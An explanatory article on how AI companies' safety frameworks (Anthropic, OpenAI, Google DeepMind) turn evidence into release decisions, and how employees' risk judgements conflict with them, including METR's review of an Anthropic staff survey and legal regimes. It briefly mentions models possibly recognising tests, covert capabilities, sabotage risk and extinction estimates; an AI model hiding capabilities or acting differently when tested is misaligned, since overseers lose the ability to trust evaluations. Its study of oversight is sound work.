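# When an organisation's safety framework and its employees' judgements of risk conflict

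## What safety frameworks are and how employees come to disagree with them

An AI safety framework is a published policy that sets out how a company assesses severe risks from its AI models and how it decides whether to train or release them. These risks include help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Employees of these companies also form their own views of these risks. Some conclude that their employer is breaking its framework, others that the framework allows too much, forbids too much or misses the danger altogether. What an employee may rightly do depends a good deal on which of these complaints is true.

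The idea of a framework grew out of work in 2023 between METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Holden Karnofsky, who later led a rewrite of Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to create a forcing function, since a company that has declared a certain kind of model unsafe without certain protections has a reason to build them quickly. Anthropic (2023) applied this idea to catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It borrowed graded safety levels from US rules for handling dangerous pathogens and committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for it to protect adequately.

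At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number more than doubled in 2025, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Six companies that made the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had no framework when METR compiled its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

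These documents began as voluntary promises and now have some legal force. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). A company can still rewrite its framework, and Anthropic has done so often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions up to 3.4, which has been in force since July 2026. The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause.

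### The terms of the dispute

A threshold is a level of model capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a new analysis. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science education make a chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI has two levels, "High", which requires safeguards before a model is released, and "Critical", which requires them while the model is still in development. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as a filter that blocks answers about pathogens or security that prevents theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

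Absolute risk is the total chance of harm from a system or an industry, whatever others do. Marginal risk is the risk that one company adds to what would exist without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period is 10% with a given company in business and 9.5% without it. The absolute risk is 10% and the marginal risk is half a percentage point. An employee who focuses on the absolute risk sees an emergency, while a colleague who focuses on the marginal risk may think the company should carry on, especially if its safety research could lower the total.

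Anthropic has changed how much weight it gives to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. In 2023 it refused to count rival language models as part of the baseline for assessing its own, because it feared a race to the bottom. Its 2026 policy lets the company base a decision to proceed partly on marginal risk, but requires additional disclosure and approval.

A personal estimate is the probability that an individual employee gives to a harm. It seldom takes the same form as the company's finding. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the expected harm from known misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) as "low", and calls severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice "very unlikely". Employees who talk about their own fears tend to give a percentage, often for the whole industry over many years.

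### Four kinds of conflict

The simplest conflict arises when a company doesn't follow its own framework. For example, a tester might discover that a model went on sale before her team had run the biological-weapons tests that the framework required first. She has strong grounds to object, because she only has to show that the company broke its commitment, not that her estimate of the risk is better than anyone else's. The dispute is about what happened, and the remedy is to report it to someone who can investigate and correct it. Anthropic has a process for staff to report noncompliance anonymously. SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

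Some publicly known cases of this first kind are very minor. According to the trade site AI Productivity, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished some evaluations three days late in the policy's first year. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), a scorecard from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, reports a persistent gap across the industry between published frameworks and actual practice. But several of the failings it lists, such as the lack of independent oversight, are shortfalls against an outside standard and need not be broken promises.

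Loose wording makes it hard to tell when a company has broken its commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development. SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but the same researchers point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation.

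An employee may also think a company is taking too much risk even when it follows its framework exactly. A biologist might agree that a model went through every required test but still believe that it would help a novice make a pathogen. An outside assessment by Stelling and colleagues supports the general complaint that frameworks are too lax. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it was prepared to accept. The scores compare companies' written frameworks with the standards of industries that have decades of practice, so a low score does not show that any particular release was dangerous.

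Later revisions have not settled the matter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with fuller frameworks, but finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads Anthropic's rewritten policy as a plan of action that commits the company to little.

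The biologist is in a weaker position than the tester because nobody has broken a promise. She simply disagrees with the people the company appointed to decide. She may well be right, but she needs a reason why her view should prevail. The natural remedy is to get the rule changed, either by persuading those who write it or through legislation.

Other employees find the framework too strict and think that breaking it would do more good. A manager might believe, for example, that a required month of testing will let a careless rival release first, and want to skip the month for the sake of safety. This reasoning is plausible, and Anthropic made a similar argument about its own policy. It came to believe that if it stopped to build safeguards while others pressed on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Williams and Freund report a further justification in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*,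 an analysis for the research organisation GovAI: the old thresholds triggered such burdensome measures that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. One executive, speaking to TIME, questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

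Anthropic published its amended policy, so critics could attack it, whereas the manager would make an exception in private and let everyone who relied on the framework go on believing that the tests had been run. Williams and Freund worried that dropping the pause pledge made Anthropic more likely to release an unacceptably risky model, but they still preferred an honest amendment to a commitment that the company would not keep in practice. On that view, the manager should argue for an amendment and run the tests in the meantime.

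The last kind of conflict is about things the framework does not cover. A researcher may find each of her company's releases acceptable but still believe that the industry as a whole is moving faster than anyone can check. Anthropic's first policy explicitly excluded broader societal processes in which AI plays an indirect part. The current one includes recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic adds that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Coverage also varies between companies. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation among its risks, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's do not, so a worry about it could be a compliance matter at Google DeepMind but fall outside the framework at the other two. Stelling and colleagues add that most companies score close to zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified.

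An employee with this complaint has nothing to enforce, and amending one company's policy would not slow the others. The remaining options are public argument, legislation, agreements between companies, or resignation. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning about the threat to humanity. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (Boston 25 News) credits that resignation with starting much of the recent debate about slowing the industry down.

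Real disagreements are harder to classify than hypothetical ones. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the automation of AI research. Roughly, a model crosses it when AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly caused much of the gain. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR then spent eleven weeks examining the claim from inside the company. According to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* by 80,000 Hours, METR's best estimate was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In a stock-market filing of 10 November, Anthropic treated the threshold as met, according to *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* on the Romanian technology site Playtech.

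Suppose an Anthropic engineer had been convinced in August that the company was already past the threshold. The engineer's complaint would be noncompliance if the people who wrote the August finding had ignored evidence they had. But if they had applied the definition fairly and it required too much proof, the complaint would be that the framework is too lax, and a noncompliance report would rightly fail. An employee who confuses the two complaints can spend months pursuing the wrong procedure.

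### Departures towards more caution and towards less

A departure is an act or refusal that breaks an institution's rule because the person judges the rule wrong in that case. It can be more cautious than the rule, as when an employee refuses a task, holds up a release or issues a warning, or less cautious, as when an employee skips a test or exempts a customer from a safeguard.

Being more cautious than a framework requires differs from being less cautious, because most of what a framework contains is a minimum. Anthropic notes in its policy that it can still hold back a model in circumstances the policy does not mention. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).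 A company that adds caution in this way breaks no commitment. An employee who does so alone may break a rule about who decides, but the safeguards stay in place. The manager who skips the tests removes a protection that other people were counting on and may never learn they have lost. Too much caution is also usually easier to correct, since a company can release a delayed model next month but cannot recall stolen weights.

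An act can be cautious in its effect on the safeguards and still make the world more dangerous. If Anthropic is right that a lone pause may let careless rivals take the lead, some refusals and delays make a catastrophe more likely. A warning that reveals confidential details is also hard to take back. Employees of AI companies disagree publicly about which danger is greater. After METR's study appeared, some prominent people in AI safety said the findings made them feel physically ill. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, feared instead that alarm over self-improving AI would lead to bans on progress in fields such as biomedicine. The same post mentions sceptics of the study at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each of these people could depart from a framework in good conscience, though not all in the same direction.

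An account of what employees should do has to answer three questions. The first is when an employee may depart from the framework at all, and how sure of the danger they must be. The second is how companies set their commitments, and who can hold them to those commitments when a rival is gaining ground. The third is whether the company's standard can be reconciled with the employee's, since both can be reasonable. A company has good reason to require everyone to follow the framework, because it cannot run on several thousand employees' separate estimates of risk, but an employee who can see that the framework is about to cause a disaster is also justified in not following it.

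## How a framework turns evidence into a decision to proceed

A company applies its framework through a series of tests, reports and approvals, and the people who control each step strongly influence the outcome. For example, testers might find that an unreleased model could replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world who know how to design a new pathogen. A well-funded group could use the model to develop a weapon that it couldn't develop otherwise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written down how they would decide what to do next, and their procedures differ.

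### Anthropic

The model would cross the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, one of four in Anthropic's policy. The company assesses such a model mainly through its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. In-house experts draft the report and have to set out what each model can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it.

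In the misalignment chapter of its August 2026 report, Anthropic built its case from eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also listed ways the case could fail. For example, models might recognise tests more often than staff believe. Claude, the company's own model, reviewed the assessment, and the chapter includes that review.

Before anyone approves a report, Anthropic asks its staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and it usually consults trusted outsiders. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them.

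The board of directors normally hears about the decision afterwards. So does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who appoint members of its board. Both receive the report and the staff comments, including any criticisms that the executives rejected.

The board and the trust get more power when marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead. If the chief executive argued, for instance, that the pathogen-designing model should go on sale because a rival already sells one with the same ability, both bodies would have to approve the report explicitly. If Anthropic also judged the risk from the whole industry to be high, it would have to explain how its safeguards compare with its rivals', what good continuing would do, and what it had done to warn the public and press for regulation.

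This is a real check, but Anthropic does not define "major role". If the executives argued that the safeguards were good enough on their own and mentioned the rival only in passing, they could reasonably conclude that they did not need the board's approval.

Anthropic schedules Risk Reports by date rather than by model release, so it could release the model between two reports. It would then have to publish a separate analysis if it judged the model significantly more capable than every model it had already analysed. The Responsible Scaling Officer would still have to approve the release, but Anthropic sets out steps for staff comment and board notice only for full Risk Reports.

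Anthropic must commission an outside review when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions themselves. The hypothetical model's skill with pathogens would not trigger a review on its own, but the trust can request one at any time. The trust must approve the reviewers, who may have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The executives have usually made their decision by then, so a reviewer can embarrass the company but not stop a release.

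### Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry

For each threshold, Anthropic's policy has one column of safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and another of safeguards it thinks every developer should adopt to keep the risk low. Anthropic separated the two in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause.

For the hypothetical model, Anthropic plans to extend the protections it already uses against simpler weapons, such as filters on the model's answers and controls on who gets access, to a wider range of uses. It would also identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding than this plan. A developer should make a strong argument that even a well-resourced group will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the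 model or stealing it. Anthropic expects this to require security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. The company does not promise to reach that level before it proceeds.

The recommendations are strictest for models that can automate AI research. The developer of such a model should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this will probably require controls that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Its own plan for that threshold consists of research projects on security, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment assessments, stronger internal testing and published reports.

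Anthropic turns parts of its plan into dated goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes these as public goals that it will grade itself on, not as hard commitments. In February 2026, for example, it set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The method had to match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such prompts. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, but it completed the goal in October 2026. It judged the goal complete by comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run against its biological-weapons filters since April.

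Anthropic makes some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. If it has a model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If every competitor at or near that level has strong safeguards, it will match them, delaying if necessary. Neither promise applies when a competitor without strong safeguards is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the choice with the company.

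An employee who finds that Anthropic has fallen short of an industry recommendation has found a breach only if the company has also failed to follow its own plan or procedures.

### OpenAI

OpenAI would probably rate the same model as Critical, its higher danger level. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches that level in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI commits to halting further development of such a model until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's response, since Anthropic could carry on with wider filters.

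Staff begin with automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, reviews the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can ask for deeper study first, such as laboratory trials or outside testing. A Safeguards Report then lists the ways the harm could happen and the measures that would prevent each one. The group considers whether those measures reduce the risk enough and makes a recommendation.

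The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice, accept any remaining risk or decide without the group. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses whether to reappoint them, which gives members some reason to avoid unwelcome advice. The strongest check on this power is the board's Safety and Security Committee, because the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee became an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter in 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

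OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. They can also report a suspected violation. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not ask its staff in general to criticise an assessment before leadership decides.

OpenAI's escape clause lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the rival's conduct. It must also announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's promises, by contrast, can lapse because of a forecast of what a competitor will soon do. However, OpenAI does not require its board to approve use of the clause.

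OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026, to a model called Astra. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The pause covered the latest models intended for release, and OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused part of its development over safety concerns.

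The commitment probably helped bring about the pause, although OpenAI was also responding to a separate security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Some work on Astra continued during the pause in environments that met new security requirements. OpenAI wrote those requirements, so it also controlled when the rest of the work could resume. In 2025 it had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, but in August 2026 it was still promising to do so. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release.

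One of the new measures gives ordinary staff unusual responsibility. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during a training run, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity, even if they can't show that something has gone wrong. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move between research, internal use and public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

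OpenAI uses a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. It covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* covers disasters that cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also adds harmful manipulation to OpenAI's list of risks, but without levels of severity, because OpenAI considers its methods in that area exploratory. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for managing the most serious risks.

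### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* published in September 2025, staff run tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model sets off an alert and proves to have reached the level, staff develop safeguards and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended this kind of review to large internal deployments of models that can accelerate AI research.

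In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind listed several internal councils, including its AGI Safety Council, as examples of bodies that might approve a plan. A committee may well be harder for one ambitious executive to override, but an employee or outsider would struggle to tell who made the final decision on a particular model. The same version has an escape clause: Google DeepMind's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

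| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive or a designee; the board can reverse the decision | A corporate governance body |
| Place for staff comment | Comments on the Risk Report go to the decision-makers, the board and the trust | Staff can request summaries and report concerns | No general comment stage |
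| Escape clause | Promises to delay depend on competitors' progress and safeguards | Can lower safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them, on three conditions | Adoption may depend on other developers (February 2025 version) |
| Outside review | Required for heavily redacted reports on models past the automated-research threshold, or if the trust asks | At the company's discretion | Not a condition of approval |

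### Where discretion enters

Tests alone rarely establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model that fails an examination on laboratory technique probably can't guide a weapons project, but one that passes might still fail in a real laboratory. OpenAI accepts this and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. Anthropic had the same difficulty in February 2026. It concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

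Judging the safeguards is harder still. OpenAI asks whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Anthropic asks its executives whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Neither company gives a maximum acceptable probability of disaster, so two experts could agree on every test result for the hypothetical model and still disagree about releasing it. At both companies, the chief executive plays a decisive part in resolving such disagreements.

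Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies and found the same weakness across the industry. They sorted their criteria into four groups and published their reasoning for every score. The last column of the table below combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion, so it shows how a framework made up of existing best practice would score.

| Group of criteria | What it covers | Median score | Best practice combined |
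|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks and modelling how they cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting an acceptable level of risk and measuring against it | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards and monitoring whether they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Deciding who decides, who challenges them and who audits | 20% | 75% |

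Companies fall furthest short of best practice on governance, although this is where they could most easily borrow from older industries such as banking and aviation, where companies already know how to appoint a risk officer or set up an audit. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and it scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the other eight companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The best scores were lowest on analysis, which suggests that no company in the industry yet has a good way to decide how much risk is too much.

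The researchers scored only whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. They also scored Anthropic before it rewrote its policy in 2026, so its leading score partly reflects the old pledge to pause. Even so, the study supports the narrower conclusion, relevant to employees, that an outsider who reads a framework often can't predict what the company will do.

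### Checking that companies follow their frameworks

Companies do most of the checking themselves. Anthropic regularly reviews its own compliance and investigates reports from staff. Such reviews can find real problems. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for showing a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step before answering. It judged the risk that the tests had seriously underestimated the model to be low. This is more worrying than a test that finishes three days late, because weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe.

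About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside firm to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The auditor could confirm that experts drafted a report, staff commented on it and the right people signed it, even if all of them had badly underestimated the danger.

When METR tried to assess Anthropic's conclusions in a Risk Report, it questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. OpenAI can bring in outside experts and testers when it thinks a release warrants it. Their opinions form part of the evidence for the Safety Advisory Group, but the experts and testers cannot block a decision.

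### What the law adds

Governments have started to make parts of this voluntary system legally binding, often using the companies' frameworks as a model. California's SB 53, which the attorney general enforces, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers above the same revenue limit will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. No other state required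 this when Illinois passed the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could help regulators find violations they would otherwise not know about and so could not punish.

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that satisfies set criteria. A company that breaks the Code loses this way of showing compliance, and the Commission can fine it if it has also broken the Act.

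Whether a broken promise breaks the law depends largely on which document contains it. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. If it released a model whose remaining risk exceeded the level it considers acceptable, it would violate that document and probably the law. The promise to halt development of a Critical model appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*. If OpenAI had ignored that promise in August, California might have had no case under the duty to follow a framework. This is not entirely clear, because the *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions.

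Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments apart from its main policy, handling SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. Mowshowitz quotes a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who works on AI policy, that this framework is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. Keeping two documents is understandable, because a company that could be fined for missing any ambitious goal would have reason to set fewer of them. But it means that some of the commitments employees care about most may have no legal force.

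A company can break the law by lying about whether it kept a purely voluntary promise. SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, as well as about its compliance with the safety framework the law requires. A company that skips a biological-weapons test found only in its voluntary policy may be acting lawfully, but it may break the law if it then knowingly claims to have run the test. An employee who suspects a breach therefore needs to know which document required the test and what the company has told the public about it.

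## How employees' estimates enter a company's finding, and why the two differ

Companies sometimes use their employees' opinions as evidence about a model, especially when the tests have become too easy to measure what it can do. The best-documented case is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Before the release, the company asked 16 employees whether the model could do a junior researcher's job, and it relied mainly on their answers to conclude that the model was below a threshold.

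### The survey of 16 employees

A model would cross that threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company had built research tasks to show that models fell short of this, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them. On one task it made code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it run 300 times faster. Since the tasks could no longer show that a model was below the threshold, Anthropic turned to its technical staff.

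Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that staff judged whether the model was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months if Anthropic improved the software and tools around it. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had given the higher answers. It had some reason to, because several seemed to have contradicted themselves. For example, some thought the model could replace a researcher but doubted it could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic concluded that each of the five had either judged an easier or different threshold, or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It reported the final count as 0 of 16. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic wrote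 that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count against the model. It chose respondents from across research and infrastructure because the heaviest users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, but this meant that some respondents probably knew the model less well. None of them had a vote on the final decision.

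### METR's review

METR spent two months reviewing this part of the Risk Report, with access to the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. Its main objection was to the survey's answer options. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the lowest option as "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Anthropic could reasonably infer from these answers that its staff thought the model would probably fall short, but the answers did not show that the risk was very low.

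METR also doubted that employees can judge these things accurately. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially doubtful that staff could predict how far Anthropic might improve a model they had hardly used. Respondents' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

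The small sample limits what Anthropic could learn, though METR considered it a minor problem. If one in six technical staff believed the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about one time in 20. Anthropic's sample was not random, and it began with five people who gave the higher answers.

The survey's framing may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and it placed the key question in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to telling staff the survey's purpose, but it thought the wording could lead them to understate the model's abilities.

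The follow-up created a similar bias because Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers implied more risk, so any corrections could only lower the count. Some of the 11 who gave the lowest answer may also have misread the question. METR added that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, but it had only summaries to judge from.

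One of the five never directly said that the model fell below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the response as negative. METR considered this a significant error. It said an accurate summary would be that one participant did not answer directly and that the other 15, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report and dropped the objection from an updated version of the review.

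The question may have been too narrow, because AI could greatly speed up research without completely replacing any researcher, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR pointed out that this could bring the same dangers as full automation, so even a unanimous and well-informed "no" would have left part of the risk unexamined.

METR (2026) still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important field of research. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the Risk Report's evidence alone. An employee who objected to the survey in February would therefore have been right that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, but could still have overestimated the risk from the model.

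### What Anthropic changed

METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". It also suggested letting people give any percentage. In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of a survey of 18 employees about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, but this time it did not do so. METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of its objections in March, which may have influenced that choice.

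The new survey had only two more participants than the first, and its results are hard to interpret. Before any follow-up, about the same share of staff gave the higher answers as in the first survey, although Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6. Employees may have raised their standards for what counts as a replacement, or the two samples may have been too small to show the difference between the models.

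Anthropic also gave the survey less weight. By April its threshold required a model that could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up progress, so a survey question about entry-level work addressed it only indirectly. The company now relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who talked to employees and observed their work. Anthropic believed this judgement was well informed but conceded that its basis was hard to show to others. Employees' views still entered the finding through the officer's impressions, which outsiders can check even less easily than a survey.

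By August, Anthropic had added a test called CoBench, which measures how many of the company's past problems a model can trace to their cause. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased system known as Model 2 scored 62.8%, and that Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. The company can repeat the test without asking anyone's opinion of the model, but the 85% figure is still a judgement.

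Senior staff also disagree about the final ratings. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Claude's review of the Risk Report disclosed that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Senior people had argued for both ratings, but the published one-word rating did not show how much they disagreed.

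### The public statements of September 2026

A few weeks later, several Anthropic researchers published their own views. Jacob Coxon resigned in early September after three years working on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His post on X accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and drew more than 110 million views. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff did not understand the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were caught in a race to build the technology first.

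Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. This is testimony about his colleagues' beliefs, and outsiders cannot check private conversations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he did not seem to be promoting the company for money.

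Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. He called the risk from existing models "low", according to a BBC report republished by Nairobi Law Monthly. He worried that AI might soon start to improve itself.

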